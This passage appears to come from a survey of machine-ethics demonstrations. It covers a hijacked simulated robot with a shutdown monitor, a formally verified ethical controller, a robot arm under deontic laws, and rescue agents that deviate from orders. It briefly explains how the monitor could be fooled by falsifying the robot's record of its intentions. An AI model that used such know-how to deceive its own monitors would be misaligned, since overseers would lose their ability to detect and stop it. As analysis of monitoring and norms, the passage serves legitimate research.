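The simulated robot in the study by Bello and colleagues also comes across an injured comrade. It can hand over a medical kit or push the comrade off a ledge into lava, and a virus forces it to attack whenever it intends to help. The study compares three versions of the story:

| Virus | Knowledge about its own actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The robot attacks |
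| Yes | Yes | The robot shuts itself down |
| No | Yes | The robot helps |

With the added knowledge, the robot concludes that its own intention caused a result if it intends an act as its own, perceives itself performing that act, and knows of no other event that would have had the same result. A monitor checks each act the robot sees itself perform, and switches the robot off if the robot's own intention did not cause the act.

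Bello and colleagues assume that the robot is obligated to help injured comrades, which explains why it intends to help, but their background formulas contain no obligation. The formulas describe the effects of helping, attacking and shutting down, and when one agent may conclude that another acted on purpose. The monitor compares an intention with an act, so it would work equally well if the robot wanted to help for some other reason.

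The second version improves on the first, but the comrade is still injured and the robot has not met its obligation. The monitor also reacts to an act only after the robot perceives it, which might be too late to stop a push. And it relies on the robot's record of its intentions, so a virus that could write "I intend to attack" into that record would get past the monitor.

People wrote the premises and worked out the proofs, and no machine had yet checked those proofs when the paper appeared in 2015. The study also assumes that every agent sees everything that happens, so the robot makes no mistakes in perception.

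### A verified controller without a deontic logic

Winfield's group later worked with specialists in verification on a controller that can be checked before the robot starts. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tested it in a series of experiments with physical robots. It adds a separate ethical layer to an ordinary controller:

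1. A planner proposes actions, including ones that the robot's ordinary goals would never suggest.
2. A simulation inside the robot predicts the consequences of each action, including what the human will do.
3. A decision module applies ethical rules to the predictions and selects an action.
4. A recorder logs the reasoning so that people can inspect it later.

Because of the first step, this controller can start a rescue by itself, unlike Arkin's governor.

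The decision module contains hand-written rules about beliefs and goals, meant to follow Asimov's three laws of robotics. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but don't recommend them as a code for real machines. A program translates the rules into a model for a model checker, which tests whether every possible run of the model satisfies a given property. The researchers used this method to verify that the module obeys the three laws, and they describe the controller as the first whose ethical reasoning had been formally verified.

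The result covers every decision the module can make, which no number of trials could, but it doesn't cover whether the simulation's predictions are accurate. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop before the hole, the module can follow its rules and still let the person fall. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, writing that verification can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

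The controller has no obligation operator and hardly needs one for this task. An engineer can make the robot call for help after a failed rescue by adding a rule with the failure as its condition. But because no formula states what the robot *ought* to do, the rules can't show that two norms conflict, or that a norm still applies after the robot has broken it.

### Robot laws for a simulated arm

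The arm that Waldner and colleagues tested gives the clearest evidence that obligations can change what a machine does. Their study uses defeasible deontic logic, where stronger rules defeat weaker ones, with one added device, the symbol ⊗. If a rule's conclusion is a ⊗ b, then a is obligatory, and if the facts show that a has failed, b becomes obligatory. With this symbol, the care robot's first two norms fit into one rule:

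nineOClock ⇒O giveMedicine ⊗ reportMissedDose

The arm pushes a cube to the opposite side of a three-by-three grid. Its main laws are:

- The cube must stay out of the centre cell. If it gets in, it must leave. (cube ⇒O ¬centre ⊗ exit)
- A yellow sign obliges the cube to visit a check-in cell first.
- If the cube checks in without having crossed the centre, the sign turns green, and the centre is then permitted. This rule is stronger than the ban.
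- If the cube crossed the centre before checking in, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

The last law works indirectly. A red sign creates a duty to enter the centre, which conflicts with the ban on entering. Neither rule is stronger, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted, and another rule requires the arm to stop whenever both are. Stopping is acceptable for an arm handling a cube on a table, but a care robot that stopped whenever its norms conflicted could leave Ann halfway out of her chair.

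People wrote the laws, but most of the facts come from learned models, unlike in the earlier demonstrations. One network predicts how the scene will look after a push, and smaller networks extract the cube's position and the sign's colour from that prediction. The logic then determines which predicted positions are illegal.

Waldner and colleagues compared three agents, each on eight tasks with 50 variations:

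| Agent | How it treats the laws | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" | Ignores them | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| "Deviant" | Accepts a penalty for each predicted violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| "Social" | Discards any push that it predicts will be illegal | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The agents share the same planner and learned models, so the laws probably caused the difference between the first and last rows. When the sign forbade the centre, the social agent moved the cube there on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign permitted it. A robot that had merely learned to avoid the centre would not have changed its behaviour with the sign. The agent's success rate is low because a violation turns the sign red, and the arm then has to stop.

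Perception errors cause most of the remaining violations. A fourth agent, which received the cube's true position from the simulator, obeyed the law 93% of the time. The learned models misplaced the cube by 3.1 centimetres on average, nearly a quarter of a cell, and by more than a whole cell in the worst 1% of cases.

These errors also led the social agent to infer duties that did not exist. It concluded 129 times that the cube had to leave the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. A care robot with a similar fault would report that Ann had missed doses she had taken.

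The social agent obeyed the law in 94.8% of the same runs if the law is read as keeping only the cube's centre point, rather than its whole footprint, out of the cell. Improving the logic or the camera cannot settle which reading is right.

In another experiment, the researchers added a law partway through each run that obliged the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the law changed, usually with a permission that the change cancelled. In 114 of those 152 runs, it was back in a legal cell one step later. By the end, it had returned to the start in 329 of the 400 runs. So people can change the norms while the machine is working, although here the change itself put the cube in violation when it had done nothing wrong.

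Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push. This addresses the worry that checking actions at run time would be too slow, at least for about a dozen rules without quantifiers.

The ⊗ symbol should be interpreted carefully in a nursing home. Waldner and colleagues describe an agent that makes up for a violation as still within the law. That description suits a cube that enters the wrong cell and then leaves, but reporting a missed dose doesn't make up for missing it. The care robot should therefore log the violation even if it then does everything the rule requires.

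### A rescue robot with orders

In the other 2026 study, *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo examined when a robot should depart from its orders. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. The user assigns one victim to the vehicle, which may come across others on the way. Any victim it doesn't reach within 45 time units is lost. The norm is to stay out of the hazard zones.

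The study compares five agents. The "amoral" agent just follows its orders. The "utilitarian" agent turns aside for any nearby victim if doing so raises a score based on lives saved, time and exposure to hazards. The "deontic" agent follows its orders but avoids the zones. A fourth agent combines the utilitarian and deontic approaches. The fifth, the "dutiful" agent, also turns aside for a victim only if it can still reach the victim it was assigned in time.

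Each agent faced the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In the first, driving through a hazard zone slowed the vehicle, and the deontic agent completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues, against 72.6% for the amoral agent. In the second, the zones did not slow the vehicle, and the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue while the deontic agent completed 81.1%, so following the norm had helped in the first condition only because the zones were slow.

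The norm therefore also prevented the rescue of almost a fifth of the assigned victims. These victims were most likely lying inside the zones, which cover just under a fifth of the grid. If so, the three agents with the norm stayed out every time "rescue this person" conflicted with "stay out of the zone". Their record of no violations in either condition is therefore less impressive than it sounds. A person who set these priorities explicitly would probably allow an exception for saving a life.

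The check on commitments helped more. Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues and saved 1.54 victims on average. The fourth agent, which had the same norm and the same score but no such check, completed 50.7% and saved 1.36. So keeping its commitment did not reduce the number of people the dutiful agent saved overall. A care robot on its way to Ann could likewise check, before stopping to help Tom, whether it would still reach her by nine.

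Despite its title, the study uses no deontic logic. "Deontic" here means that the program ranks some states above others. Before each move, it compares the resulting state with the alternatives and switches to a better one if it can. The program doesn't prove that any move is forbidden, and it stores the user's order as a task on a list without recording whom the robot owes it to. People wrote the score, the norm and the conditions for turning aside.

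### The demonstrations side by side

Almost no study used both physical robots and a large number of trials. The two studies with more than a thousand runs took place entirely in simulation, and only the one with the robot arm derived its verdicts from obligations.

| Demonstration | Physical or simulated | Inputs | Trials | Compared with | Work done by obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akratic robots, 2014 | Physical | Hand-written | Two staged sequences | The same robot without ethical control | They define the failure |
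| Dumbing pill, 2015 | Both | Hand-written, plus the robot's record of its own speech | A showing, with no run count | Two muted robots | None |
| One medical kit | Simulated | Hand-written | A video | Nothing | They create the dilemma |
| Hijacked robot, 2015 | Simulated | Hand-written | Three versions of one story | The same robot without the monitor | They supply a motive, but not the proof |
| Verified controller | Physical | Hand-written rules, with predictions from a built-in simulation | A series of experiments, plus a check of every possible decision | Asimov's laws, as the standard to meet | No obligation operator |
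| Robot laws, 2026 | Simulated | Hand-written laws, learned perception and predictions | 400 runs per agent | An agent without laws, one with penalties and one with perfect perception | They determine which pushes the planner discards |
| Rescue vehicle, 2026 | Simulated | Hand-written | 1,000 scenarios per agent in each of two conditions | An agent that only follows orders | A preference between states, with no proof |
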